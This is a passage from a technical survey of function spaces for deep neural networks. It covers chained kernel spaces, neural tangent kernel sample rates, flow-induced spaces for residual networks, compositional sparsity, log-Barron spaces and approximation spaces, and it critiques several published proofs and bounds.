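composed functions:  x → B₁ → σ → A₁ → y → B₂ → σ → A₂ → output
ordinary network:    x → W₁ → σ ───── W₂ ─────→ σ → W₃ → output
```

The vector y is an extra layer without an activation function. Its size limits the rank of the product B₂A₁, and the resulting set of functions depends on that size. This set need not be a vector space. If y is a single number, the maps (x_1, 0) and (0, x_2) are both compositions, but their sum is the identity on the plane, which cannot be written as a continuous map from the plane to the real numbers followed by a continuous map back.

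The objection applies to the chains of Parhi and Nowak. Heeringa and colleagues also place the spaces of Bartolucci and colleagues in this group, but each map in those compositions begins with the activation function, so only one matrix lies between consecutive hidden layers. For those spaces, the only part of the objection that still holds is that their penalty is not a norm.

### Composing kernels

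Heeringa and colleagues compose kernels, which passes more than y to the next layer. For a shallow network, let the kernel K(x, (w, b)) = σ(w·x + b) be the output of the neuron (w, b) at the input x. For a fixed x, this is a function K_x on the set of all neurons that gives each neuron's output. Composing functions passes a few weighted sums of these outputs to the next layer, while composing kernels passes on all of K_x.

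A neuron in the second hidden layer takes one weighted sum of the list, which is some function f(x) in the shallow space, adds a bias b and applies σ. The pair (f, b) therefore labels the neuron, and the kernel of a three-layer network is

K²(x, (f, b)) = σ(f(x) + b) β(f, b),

where the positive factor β keeps the kernel bounded. Members of the new space are integrals of K² against signed measures on the pairs (f, b), and the norm is the least total mass of such a measure. Further layers repeat the step.

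For example, the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x_1| − |x_2|) is a single second-layer neuron with f = −|x_1| − |x_2| and b = 1. Here f has norm 4. With β = 1/(‖f‖ + |b|) = 1/5, the pyramid is 5 times a kernel function, so its norm is at most 5.

That value matches the nested path norm. Heeringa and colleagues prove that, for the ReLU and this β, the chain space is the nested space of E and Wojtowytsch, with the same norm. For ReLU networks, chaining kernels therefore gives the existing nested space, along with a second space of functions on the weights, whose norm directly gives the Rademacher complexity of the unit ball.

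Their main theorem is that every deep network lies in the chain space of its depth and, conversely, that on a set of N data points, every function in the space equals a network with at most N neurons in each hidden layer. All these networks share every weight except those of the last layer. In the proof, N numbers describe a function on N points, so at most N suitable neurons form a basis for all the functions that a layer can produce there. Every neuron in the next layer can then take its input from these same neurons.

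Nakhleh and Nowak allow up to N^(L−ℓ) neurons in hidden layer ℓ for the same ReLU space. The bounds differ because the basis argument matches functions only at the data points, and the matching function can have a larger norm than the original. For example, 11σ(x) − 10σ(x + 0.1) and the neuron σ(x − 1) both equal 0 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 2, but on [−1, 2] the first has Barron norm 22 and the neuron has Barron norm 2.

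Heeringa and colleagues state their data-fitting theorem for the whole input domain, but their proof restricts the domain to the data points. The proof does not show that a network with N neurons per layer has the smallest norm over all inputs, so it leaves unsettled how wide the layers of an optimal network must be.

### Hilbert ladders and fixed architectures

The Barron space is a union of kernel spaces, one for each distribution of the inner weights. Zhengdao Chen's neural Hilbert ladders (2024) extend this description to deeper networks. As Heeringa and colleagues present the construction, the ladder starts from the kernel x·x′ and builds each new kernel from random functions g in the Hilbert space of the previous one:

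k_new(x, x′) = ∫ σ(g(x)) σ(g(x′)) dπ(g).

Each choice of the distributions π gives a ladder with a Hilbert space at the top. For instance, if π puts all its mass on a single g, the top space contains only the multiples of σ(g). The complexity of f is the smallest product, over all ladders, of the norm of f in the top space and a weight that depends on the ladder.

With one hidden layer and a suitable choice of weight, this construction gives the Barron space. Each Hilbert space in a ladder is also a chain of kernels in the sense of Heeringa and colleagues, but minimising over ladders does not preserve the Hilbert structure. The complexity is only a quasi-norm, and this holds only when the activation function is homogeneous.

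Rui Wang, Yuesheng Xu and Mingsong Yan instead fix the depth and widths of the networks. They construct a reproducing kernel Banach space from linear combinations of whole networks with this architecture, together with the limits of such combinations. The space is therefore linear, although the set of networks with this architecture is not.

### The neural tangent kernel on composed functions

When a network is so wide that training barely moves its weights, gradient descent acts like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, July 2026) compares this kernel with the best possible estimator over a composed space. The inputs are uniform on the unit circle, and the target is a composition of L shallow ReLU networks with at most w neurons each. R bounds both the target's absolute value and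 the sum of the layer norms of Parhi and Nowak. The labels carry noise with variance of order R². For n samples, the worst-case squared error of the best estimator lies between orders Lw²R²/n and L²w²R²/n, up to logarithmic factors.

The kernel represents a target as a sum of waves, and its eigenvalue at frequency k is of order D²/k², where D is the depth of the network behind the kernel. Extra depth therefore does not slow the decay of the eigenvalues with frequency. A sawtooth made by composing L tent functions has w = 2 and R = 6L, but its main frequency is 2^(L−1). Ganguli and Constantinescu conclude that the kernel needs at least order 4^L/(D²ε²) samples to reach error ε, while the best estimator needs at most order L⁴/ε², up to logarithms.

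The proof of the 4^L rate has a gap. It uses a result that every estimator does badly on at least one function with a given kernel norm. Ganguli and Constantinescu apply this result to the sawtooth, but an estimator that does badly on some function need not do badly on the sawtooth. If the result did apply to the sawtooth, it would also apply to the best estimator and contradict their own upper bound.

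A direct estimate suggests a smaller rate. Kernel regression with penalty λ shrinks the wave at frequency k by the factor μ_k/(μ_k + λ), where μ_k is the eigenvalue. To keep the sawtooth's main frequency, λ can be at most of order D²/4^L. About 2^L frequencies then survive, and noise enters through each of them, so the number of samples is of order 2^L times the noise variance, which grows like L². For fixed ε and D, and without constants and logarithms:

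| Tents L | Published kernel rate, 4^L | Direct estimate, L²·2^L | Best estimator, at most L⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| 12 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 5.9 × 10^5 | 20,736 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 4.2 × 10^8 | 160,000 |

The kernel is exponentially worse in both cases, but at 12 tents the factor is about 28 instead of 810. Ganguli and Constantinescu find no exponential gap for targets that contain only frequencies up to a fixed limit. In their experiments with single cosine waves, the kernel had the lower error at 5,000 samples.

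They also tested the product of 4 out of 30 coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1. With 10,000 samples, the kernel did no better than always predicting zero, while a network with 512 hidden neurons reached an error of 3 × 10^(−7). That network has a single hidden layer, so the experiment shows the value of learned features but does not test depth. On the sawtooth, once L reached about 5, every training run stalled at an error of 1/12, the same as a constant prediction, whatever the architecture or optimiser. The polynomial sample bound therefore applies to an estimator that ordinary training did not find.

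## Flow-induced spaces for residual networks

The deep spaces described so far are for networks with a fixed number of layers and growing width. For residual networks, E and colleagues instead fixed the width and let the depth go to infinity.

A residual network carries a state z of D numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds a correction to it. With L layers, the rule is

z_(l+1) = z_l + (1/L) U_l σ(W_l z_l),

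where W_l is an m × D matrix and U_l is a D × m matrix. The correction is thus a two-layer network with m neurons and D outputs. At the end, the network returns α·z_L for some vector α. The initial state consists of the input x, a constant 1 that replaces the biases, and zeros. E and colleagues leave the 1 out of their general definition, but their comparison with the Barron space needs it. Without it, every function would satisfy f(cx) = cf(x) for c > 0, so the space would contain no nonzero constants.

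### From layers to a flow

Suppose the weights of layer l are a random draw from a distribution ρ_t, where t = l/L. Each correction is small, so many successive layers act on almost the same state and their corrections average out. As L grows, the state follows a differential equation on the time interval from 0 to 1:

dz/dt = average of U σ(W z) over (U, W) drawn from ρ_t.

At each instant, the velocity is an infinitely wide two-layer network applied to the current state. The output is f(x) = α·z(1). Blocks with one neuron (m = 1) give every such function, although the choice of m can affect the norm.

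E and colleagues call this convergence a compositional law of large numbers. Suppose the state is a single positive number z that starts at x, and each of L layers multiplies it by 1 or by 1 + 2/L with equal probability. The average velocity is z, so the flow ends at ex ≈ 2.72x. A network with 100 layers typically ends within about 10% of that value, and one with 10,000 layers within about 1%.

The proof follows the gap between the network's state and the flow. Each layer changes the gap in three ways:

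- It stretches the existing gap by a factor of at most about 1 + C/L, where C depends on the size of the weights.
- Its random correction differs from the average correction by an amount of order 1/L.
- The flow's velocity changes slightly during the step, which adds an error of order 1/L².

The random differences have mean zero and are independent of the gap so far, so only their squares add up on average. There are L of these squares, each of order 1/L², so the final mean squared gap is of order 1/L. E and colleagues obtain the bound 4C²e^(3C)/L for large L. If ρ_t varies with t, its rate of change must be bounded, so that neighbouring layers sample from nearly the same distribution.

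### The norm of a flow

To measure a flow, E and colleagues follow a second vector N, which also has D entries. It starts at (1, …, 1) and satisfies the linear equation

dN/dt = A_t N, with A_t = average of |U||W| over ρ_t.

The bars take absolute values entry by entry. Entry (i, j) of A_t is the average weight with which coordinate j feeds coordinate i through the neurons of a block. So N_i(t) is the total weight of all routes that reach coordinate i by time t, including the route that skips every block. The flow norm of f, a path norm in continuous time, is the smallest value of |α|·N(1) over all flows that produce f. Since no coordinate of z can exceed the matching entry of N in absolute value, |f(x)| never exceeds the flow norm.

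The one-dimensional flow dz/dt = cz, starting from x between 0 and 1, gives f(x) = e^c x and N(t) = e^(|c|t). For c = 10, N is 148 at t = 1/2 and 22,026 at t = 1. The corresponding total is 2^10 = 1,024 for a finite network with 10 layers and 13,781 for one with 100 layers. For c = −10, the state shrinks to 0.00005x, but N still grows to 22,026 because it depends on |c|. Taking the smallest value over all flows corrects this, since the flow dz/dt = 0 with α = e^(−10) gives the same function with a value of 0.00005.

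A version with exponent p replaces each average in A_t by a p-th-power mean, as for the Barron norm. The law of large numbers also requires ρ_t to change gradually, which the flow norm does not guarantee. E and colleagues therefore define a larger quantity, called the augmented norm here. It adds three terms to |α|·N(1):

- the sum of the entries of N(1) minus D, which is the total weight gained during the flow;
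- the sum of the entries of A_0, the weight at the start;
- the fastest rate at which the velocity and the total weight change with t.

### Barron functions and their compositions

Every Barron function f can be represented by a flow whose velocity doesn't depend on the coordinate that changes. The state starts at (x, 1, 0), and only the last coordinate changes, accumulating the outputs of the neurons aσ(b·x + c). The velocity is therefore constant in time, and the last coordinate ends at f(x). The corresponding entry of N grows linearly from 1 to 1 + ‖f‖_B.

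E and colleagues conclude that the augmented norm is at most 2‖f‖_B + 1. They leave out the starting weight, which their definition includes and which equals ‖f‖_B here, so this flow gives 3‖f‖_B + 1. The inclusion holds with either bound.

The flow-induced space is strictly larger than the Barron space. With one more spare coordinate, a flow can compute a Barron function g in the first half of the time and apply a one-variable Barron function h to the result in the second half. E and colleagues prove that h(g(x)) then has flow norm at most (‖h‖_B + 1)(‖g‖_B + 1), provided g takes values in [0, 1]. For 100 inputs, the distance to the unit sphere, |1 − |x||, has this form with g = |x|/10. Its flow norm is at most 34 × 21 = 714, but it is not a Barron function.

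This composition result concerns the flow norm, but the direct theorem below requires a finite augmented norm with p = 2. The switch from g to h halfway through is a jump in ρ_t, which makes the augmented norm infinite. Slowing the first computation to a halt before starting the second removes the jump, and rescaling all neurons to equal strength makes the mean squares finite. With both changes, the direct theorem also covers compositions.

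### Are these norms?

E and colleagues write that they use "space" and "norm" loosely and did not investigate the point, but the augmented norm is not a norm. Let |α| be the sum of the absolute entries of α, and let K be the weight gained during the flow. No coordinate moves by more than K, so f lies within |α|K of an affine function. The augmented norm is at least |α| + K, which is at least 2√(|α|K). The function f(x) = sσ(x − 1/2) differs from every affine function by at least s/8 somewhere on [0, 1], so its augmented norm is at least 2√(s/8), or about 0.007 for s = 0.0001. For s = 1, the bound 3‖f‖_B + 1 shows that the augmented norm is at most 5.5. A norm would scale in proportion to s, so it could be at most 0.00055 for s = 0.0001.

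The flow norm scales correctly, because multiplying α by a constant multiplies f by the same constant. Addition is a problem because running two flows side by side to produce f + g takes more coordinates and a second copy of the input, while the definition fixes D and allows only one copy. If D could grow and the initial state could contain copies of the input, the triangle inequality would hold. With D fixed, it is unclear whether the space is closed under addition.

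### The direct and inverse theorems

Let Q be the augmented norm of f with p = 2, and choose any δ between 0 and 1. The direct theorem says that for large enough L, some residual network with L layers satisfies

mean squared error ≤ Q²/L^(1−δ),

with a path norm at most 9 times the augmented norm for p = 1. Depth thus does what width does for two-layer networks, at nearly the same rate.

The theorem holds only for

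L ≥ C(m⁴D⁶Q⁵(Q + D)²)^(3/δ).

With 100 inputs, D = 102, m = 1, Q = 10 and δ = 1/2, the right-hand side is about 10^127 before the constant C. It exceeds 10^63 even for δ close to 1, where the error bound barely decreases with depth. The theorem therefore describes a limit and gives no guidance on the depth of a real network. The simple argument above gives a rate of 1/L, but its constant is exponential in the size of the weights. To replace that constant by Q², E and colleagues track how each error passes through later layers. This requires smoothing the corner of the ReLU, by an amount that shrinks as L grows, and the smoothing causes the loss of L^δ in the rate.

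The inverse theorem concerns residual networks of growing depth that converge to f at every point, with D and m fixed and every weight at most c_0 in absolute value. It shows that f is the output of a flow with finite flow norm, even for p = ∞. If the flow norms of the networks also stay below some c_1, so does the flow norm of f. The distributions ρ_t describe how the weights are mixed across nearby layers in the limit. For example, if the layers alternate between two settings of the weights, the alternation becomes infinitely fast as the depth grows, and in the limit ρ_t gives each setting probability 1/2. The general proof obtains such mixtures for every bounded sequence of weights.

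The bound that E and colleagues print for the p = ∞ norm, 2e^(m(c_0²+1))D²c_0/m, is wrong. With D = 10, m = 1, all weights equal to 1, ten inputs and no constant coordinate, the limit function equals 10e^10, about 220,000, at x = (1, …, 1). Its norm must be at least that large, but the printed formula gives 1,478. The equation for N instead gives c_0 D e^(mc_0²D), which is exponential in D. The theorem still holds, since it needs only a finite bound.

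The direct theorem assumes that ρ_t changes gradually, but the flow given by the inverse theorem may violate this assumption because its ρ_t can jump at any time. For two-layer networks, by contrast, the direct and inverse theorems use the same norm.

### The sample bound

The Rademacher bound needs yet another quantity. E and colleagues start N at 2 instead of 1 and double its growth rate, so a route through k blocks counts 2^k times as much as before, apart from the doubled start. Functions whose modified augmented norm (p = 2) is at most Q have Rademacher complexity at most

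18Q √(2 log(2d)/n).

For Q = 10, a million samples and 100 inputs, this is 0.59, compared with 0.065 for the Barron ball of the same radius. The doubling also increases Q. For the one-dimensional flow with c = 5, it raises the final value of N from 148 to about 44,000. In one dimension the modified total is at most about the square of the original, but this bound does not hold in general for several coordinates. In their 2020 survey, E and colleagues still did not know whether the factor 2 was only a technical difficulty.

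The survey also reports a risk bound for training with a penalty on the weighted path norm, the finite-network counterpart of this quantity. For a Barron target f, the bound on the fitted network's squared test error is of order ‖f‖_B²/(Lm) + ‖f‖_B/√n, up to logarithmic factors. L blocks of m neurons therefore have the same guarantee as a two-layer network with Lm neurons. The bound shows that depth does no harm on Barron functions, but not that it helps, because the bound depends on the target through its Barron norm.

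### Membership means finding a flow

The approach gives direct and inverse theorems for an architecture that people use, with the width held fixed, but it does not describe the functions in the space. The Barron space has a Radon formula for a closely related norm and a test based on folds. For the flow-induced space, the only general way to show that a function belongs is to construct a flow that produces it. Showing that a function f does not belong is even harder, because the only available lower bounds on its norm are its size and its slope in each input direction. We do not yet know, for example, which kinks a flow can produce or how much the space grows with D.

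### Training very deep residual networks

Later work has used the same limit to study training. Zhiyan Ding and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient-trained residual networks approach a flow of this kind when both the depth L and the block width M go to infinity, with an error of order 1/L + 1/√M for fixed D. This limit looked unrealistic because practical networks have M comparable to D. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that depth alone is enough. After a fixed number of gradient steps from a standard random initialisation, the error is of order 1/L + 1/√(LM), even for M = 1. With L = M = 100, the width term falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This again follows from the law of large numbers, because the flow averages over all LM neurons and not over each layer separately. Training complicates the proof by making the weights depend on one another, but Chizat shows that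 this dependence vanishes in the limit.

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) then let the state dimension D grow as well. In *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, they obtained an error of order 1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D. With P parameters, the best shape gives an error of order P^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as many parameters. Their experiments match this rate for the hidden state and suggest P^(−1/5) for the output.

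In November, the same three authors, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), showed in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* that the limit is ordinary gradient descent on a flow whose initial weights are Gaussian. The state never leaves the space spanned by the input and output embeddings, so with 100 inputs and one output, a flow with 101 coordinates reproduces the infinite-dimensional limit exactly. They also dropped an earlier requirement that M be at least of order D, using an argument that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found from a single prompt. For linear residual networks, *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) shows that the order in which width and depth go to infinity does not affect the limit at any fixed number of training steps.

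The two 2026 papers by Chaintron and colleagues assume a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU, and their constants may grow exponentially or faster with the number of steps. Their results also fit poorly with the flow norm. At initialisation, a neuron's inner weights u and outer weights v are independent with mean zero, so the average velocity is zero and the state does not move. But the average of |v_i||u_j| is 2/π for standard Gaussian weights, so N grows to e^(2D/π), which is about 4 × 10^27 for D = 100. The function has a small norm, because a flow with zero weights also produces it, but a bound computed from a trained network's weights would start from the larger value.

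## Classes of target functions that deep networks approximate well

All the spaces so far are defined by the functions a network can represent under a bound on the size of its weights. Approximation theorists also work in the opposite direction, fixing a class of target functions and proving that deep networks approximate every member without the curse of dimensionality.

### Functions of many variables built from functions of few

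In *Why and When Can Deep* (2016), Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues study functions such as

f(x) = h_7(h_5(h_1(x_1, x_2), h_2(x_3, x_4)), h_6(h_3(x_5, x_6), h_4(x_7, x_8))).

A function is compositionally sparse if it is composed of functions with few inputs each, arranged in any directed graph without cycles. For example, seven functions of two variables, arranged in a binary tree with three levels, make up a function of eight variables.

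Suppose that each piece has m continuous derivatives, and that the largest absolute values of the piece and its derivatives add up to at most 1. A two-layer network with a smooth activation then approximates a piece to within ε everywhere, using on the order of ε^(−2/m) neurons. We put seven such networks together in the same tree. The networks at the bottom are off by at most ε. A piece never changes by more than the larger of the changes in its two inputs, so the middle level is off by at most 2ε and the output by at most 3ε. The whole tree therefore takes about 7ε^(−2/m) neurons. For a function of eight variables with m derivatives and no known structure, the count is ε^(−8/m). With an error of 0.01 and no constants:

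| Derivatives m | Eight variables, no structure | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^16 | 70,000 |
| 2 | 10^8 | 700 |
| 4 | 10^4 | 70 |

For a function of 64 variables built as a binary tree of two-input functions, with m = 2 derivatives and accuracy ε = 0.01, the bounds on the number of units, ignoring constants, are 10^64 for a shallow network and 6,300 for a deep network with the same tree structure. When the function is composed along a general graph, each constituent function with k inputs and m derivatives adds a term of order ε^(−k/m), so the constituent with the largest k/m determines the rate.

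The middle column is a worst case over all functions with m derivatives, and trees are a small part of them, so the table doesn't prove that two-layer networks fail on trees. Poggio and colleagues add a theorem meant to show a gap between two-layer and deeper networks, but its lower bound on the error of two-layer networks with N neurons and d inputs is of order 2^(−N/(d−1)). This is far below their upper bound for deeper networks, of order N^(−4/d), so the two bounds don't prove a gap. A gap has been proven for Daniely's function, which is a tree of products and sums followed by a function of one variable, although that last function oscillates faster as d grows.

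Poggio and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. With or without shared weights across positions, networks whose neurons take input from only a small patch of the layer below did clearly better than fully connected ones. This fits the theorem, which depends only on the number of inputs per piece.

### How little the word "sparse" rules out

Limiting each piece of a composition to a few inputs does not by itself restrict the class of functions, as Dahmen (2022) points out in *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations*. By a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, every continuous function of eight variables on the cube can be built from addition and 153 continuous functions of one variable. Those one-variable functions can be very rough. If their slopes always stayed below a common bound, about 1/ε parameters would be enough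 to approximate every Lipschitz function of eight variables to accuracy ε, but even deep networks need on the order of ε^(−4). The class is small because the pieces are required to be smooth.

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, argue that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because the computation can be unrolled into a polynomial number of gates with two inputs each. The class therefore includes nearly every function of practical interest, but its members aren't necessarily learnable. For example, the parity of 50 bits can be written as a tree of 49 two-input functions a + b − 2ab, but gradient descent gets almost no signal about which bits matter.

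### A norm budget instead of a neuron count

Bounds that count neurons are of no use for learning when a network has more parameters than data points. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, instead limit the weights by a budget K:

‖W_L‖ · √(‖W_1‖² + ‖b_1‖² + 1) ⋯ √(‖W_(L−1)‖² + ‖b_(L−1)‖² + 1) ≤ K.

Without the biases and the ones, the left side is the product that weight decay minimises.

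They assume that the inputs lie in [−1, 1]^d and that each piece lies in the unit ball of a Hölder space of order s > 0. For s = 2 this means that the piece has a Lipschitz gradient, and for s < 1 that it changes by at most |x − y|^s between two points x and y. Let the graph have q levels, let every piece have k inputs and the same s ≥ 1, and let r be the largest whole number below s. Then some ReLU network with H = 2q⌈log₂(k + r)⌉ + 2q hidden layers and budget K has a largest error of at most a constant times

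K^(−2s/(2q + (H + q)k)).

The width can be anything above a threshold that grows like a power of K. If the pieces differ, the piece with the worst rate determines the overall rate. Roughness also accumulates through the levels. An error δ that passes through two pieces with s = 1/2 becomes δ^(1/4), so a Lipschitz piece below them has an effective smoothness of 1/4.

For the eight-input tree with s = 2, we have q = 3, k = 2 and H = 18, and the error falls like K^(−1/12). The theorem for functions without structure gives K^(−2/45). Halving the error requires increasing the budget K by a factor of 4,096 with the tree and about 6 million without it.

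The bound on excess risk has two terms. In this example, the squared approximation error is of order K^(−1/6), and the gap between training and test error is at most of order K/√n for n samples. The two terms are equal when K = n^(3/7). If the labels are bounded, the network that fits the data best for this K has an excess risk of order n^(−1/14), however wide it is.

That rate is slow. The next table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the excess risk when s = 2, under the norm-based bound and under the bounds that Huang and colleagues quote from earlier work. For trees, that earlier work covers networks with fewer parameters than samples.

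| Inputs | Tree, norm budget | Tree, parameter count | No structure, classical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,384 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 128 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 2.8 | 8.6 × 10^9 |
| 1,024 | 4.4 × 10^12 | 2.8 | 2.3 × 10^77 |

With eight inputs, the norm-based bound is worse than the classical rate for functions with no structure, and it becomes better only at around 128 inputs. Huang and colleagues give no matching lower bounds, so it is unclear how much of this loss is unavoidable and how much comes from the proof.

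### The log-Barron space

Barron's Fourier condition gives each wave a weight proportional to its frequency. According to Song, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space*, Liao and Ming had already relaxed the weight to a small power |ξ|^s, at the price of a depth of about 1/(2s). Song and colleagues go further and use a logarithm. With f(x) = ∫ e^(2πiξ·x) f̂(ξ) dξ, their norm is

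B = ∫ log₂(2 + |ξ|₁) |f̂(ξ)| dξ, where |ξ|₁ = |ξ_1| + … + |ξ_d|.

A wave with |ξ|₁ = 1,022 now has weight 10.

Let A = ∫ |f̂(ξ)| dξ be the total amplitude of f. For every m, some ReLU network of width d + 4 and depth 6mB/A approximates f on the unit cube with a root-mean-square error of at most 2π²A/√m.

The proof first writes a cosine as an average of simpler waves, each a row of evenly spaced triangular bumps. As with Telgarsky's sawtooth, depth reduces the number of neurons needed. A row of 2^20 bumps takes about three million neurons in a single hidden layer but only 43 in a deep network, which applies the tent map 20 times and then makes one bump. The depth needed for a wave is about the logarithm of its frequency, which is the source of the weight in the norm. The proof then draws m waves at random, as in Barron's argument, and the network computes them one after another. In each layer,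 d neurons carry the input forward, three work on the current wave and one keeps the running sum.

For A = 1 and an error of 0.1, m is about 39,000. If the typical wave has |ξ|₁ = 1,022, the depth is about 2.3 million. Most of this depth comes from keeping the network narrow. A network that computes the waves side by side would need only about 11 layers, with a width of about 117,000, so the high frequencies require little depth.

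The weaker condition allows some very rough functions. For example, the sum of k^(−3) cos(2π · 2^k x) over k = 1, 2, 3, …, multiplied by a smooth function that decays at infinity, has a finite norm but isn't Lipschitz. Measured in ordinary derivatives, though, the gain is small. The space contains every function with more than d/2 square-integrable derivatives, and Song and colleagues show that d/2 is not enough. With d = 100 inputs, 51 derivatives are enough, compared with 52 for Barron's condition.

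Depth doesn't help with the total amplitude either. The Barron constant of the product g(x_1) ⋯ g(x_d), where g is a combination of cosines, grows exponentially with d. For this function, the theorem requires m to be about 10^24 for 100 inputs and an error of 0.1.

For functions of norm at most Q, Song and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity by a constant times Q√(d/n). Their proof replaces an average of maxima with the maximum of the averages, which can be smaller and so does not give an upper bound, but a standard concentration argument repairs this step.

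### Classifiers with a Barron boundary

A classifier that returns 1 on a region and 0 outside it jumps at the boundary, so no space of Lipschitz functions contains it. In *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022) put the Barron condition on the boundary rather than on the classifier. Near each of its points, the boundary must be the graph of a function that gives one coordinate in terms of the others and satisfies Barron's Fourier condition. They also assume that the data fall within a strip of width ε around such a graph with probability at most of order ε^α, where 0 < α ≤ 1. Uniformly distributed data satisfy this with α = 1.

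Under these assumptions, a ReLU network with three hidden layers and on the order of d + N neurons misclassifies at most a fraction of order d^(3/2) N^(−α/2) of the inputs. Part of the network approximates g with a maximum error of order √(d/N). A steep ramp then maps g minus the remaining coordinate to an output near 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the difference. Mistakes can happen only in a thin strip around the boundary, and the probability that an input falls in this strip gives the rate. A last step joins the patches of the boundary.

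With 100 uniformly distributed input variables, a 1% error rate takes about 10^10 neurons, ignoring constant factors. For uniform data the exponent is nearly optimal. If the size of the weights grows at most polynomially with their number W, the error can't fall faster than about W^(−1/2−1/(d−1)), which is W^(−0.51) for 100 input variables. Without the assumption about strips, there is no rate, since the data could all lie close to the boundary.

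Caragea and colleagues learn from n correctly labelled examples by choosing the network that makes the fewest training mistakes. For uniform data, its error rate is of order d^(3/4) n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks* (Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2021) adds lower bounds that also hold for other types of boundary.

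The rate improves if few data points lie near the boundary. Suppose a point lies within ε of the boundary with probability of order ε^γ. García and Petersen (2024), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, then let the network size N grow like n^(2/(2+γ)), where n is the number of samples. With this choice, the approximation error N^(−γ/2) and the estimation error N/n are both of order n^(−γ/(2+γ)), up to logarithmic factors. This is n^(−1/3) for γ = 1 and n^(−0.8) for γ = 8.

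### Approximation spaces

Another way to define a function space is by the approximation rate. *Approximation spaces of deep neural networks* (Gribonval, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2019) puts a function in the space of rate α if networks with n nonzero weights approximate it with an error of at most a constant times n^(−α). In another version, n is the number of neurons, and in either version the depth may be fixed or grow with n. For the ReLU, these are complete quasi-normed spaces under mild conditions, and allowing skip connections doesn't change them.

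Networks of fixed depth L with n weights can't approximate a nonzero function at a rate faster than n^(−2⌊L/2⌋) if the function has three continuous derivatives and vanishes near the edge of the domain. Along a line, such a network has at most on the order of n^(⌊L/2⌋) linear pieces, and approximating a curved function with p linear pieces gives an error of order p^(−2) at best. The rate is therefore limited to n^(−2) at depth 3 and n^(−10) at depth 10.

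If depth can grow without limit, a fast approximation rate does not imply any classical smoothness. Let S_k be the sawtooth with 2^k pieces, and take the sum of 2^(−k/100) S_k over all k ≥ 1. A network with three neurons per layer computes one more term with each layer, so the error falls exponentially with depth, and about 1,400 layers bring it below 0.01. The function therefore has approximation rate α for every α > 0, but it is about as rough as |x|^(1/100) at 0. Gribonval and colleagues prove that, for unbounded depth, none of the approximation spaces defined by these rates fits inside a Besov space of positive smoothness.

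Conversely, smoothness αd guarantees the rate α, over a certain range, for sufficiently deep networks whose activation is a power of the ReLU. This is the classical rate, which suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

### Sufficient conditions without an inverse theorem

The theorems on trees, Fourier weights and boundaries give sufficient conditions for efficient approximation. Nobody has shown the converse, that every function computed by a deep network of low complexity lies in one of these classes with a moderate norm, and there are counterexamples if complexity means the number of neurons. A sawtooth formed by composing 30 tent functions takes 60 neurons and has slope 2^30, while a composition of pieces from the Hölder unit ball with s ≥ 1 never has a slope above 1. The product of 100 factors g(x_i) is a tree of 199 simple pieces whose errors at most add up, but the log-Barron theorem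 requires an enormous network to approximate it. An approximation space contains, by definition, every function that networks approximate at its rate, but its members have not been described in other terms, beyond the partial comparison with Besov spaces.

It is also unclear how these classes relate to F_L, the space that weight decay induces at depth L. Ongie and Parhi ask which compositionally sparse classes lie inside it, and results on shallow networks give part of the answer. If every piece is a Barron function, two-layer networks with bounded weights converge to each piece. A piece with two inputs meets this condition if it has four square-integrable derivatives. Composing the networks merges neighbouring weight matrices, and the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms. The composed networks therefore have bounded weights too, so a tree with q levels lies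 in F_(q+1). The class with s = 1 does not lie in F_L at any depth, because it contains, up to scaling, the sine series whose slope is a Weierstrass function, and the size of that series is infinite at every depth. The cases in between remain open. The log-Barron space and the classifiers include functions that aren't Lipschitz. F_L excludes these functions at every depth, so the weights of networks that approximate them must grow without limit as the error shrinks.
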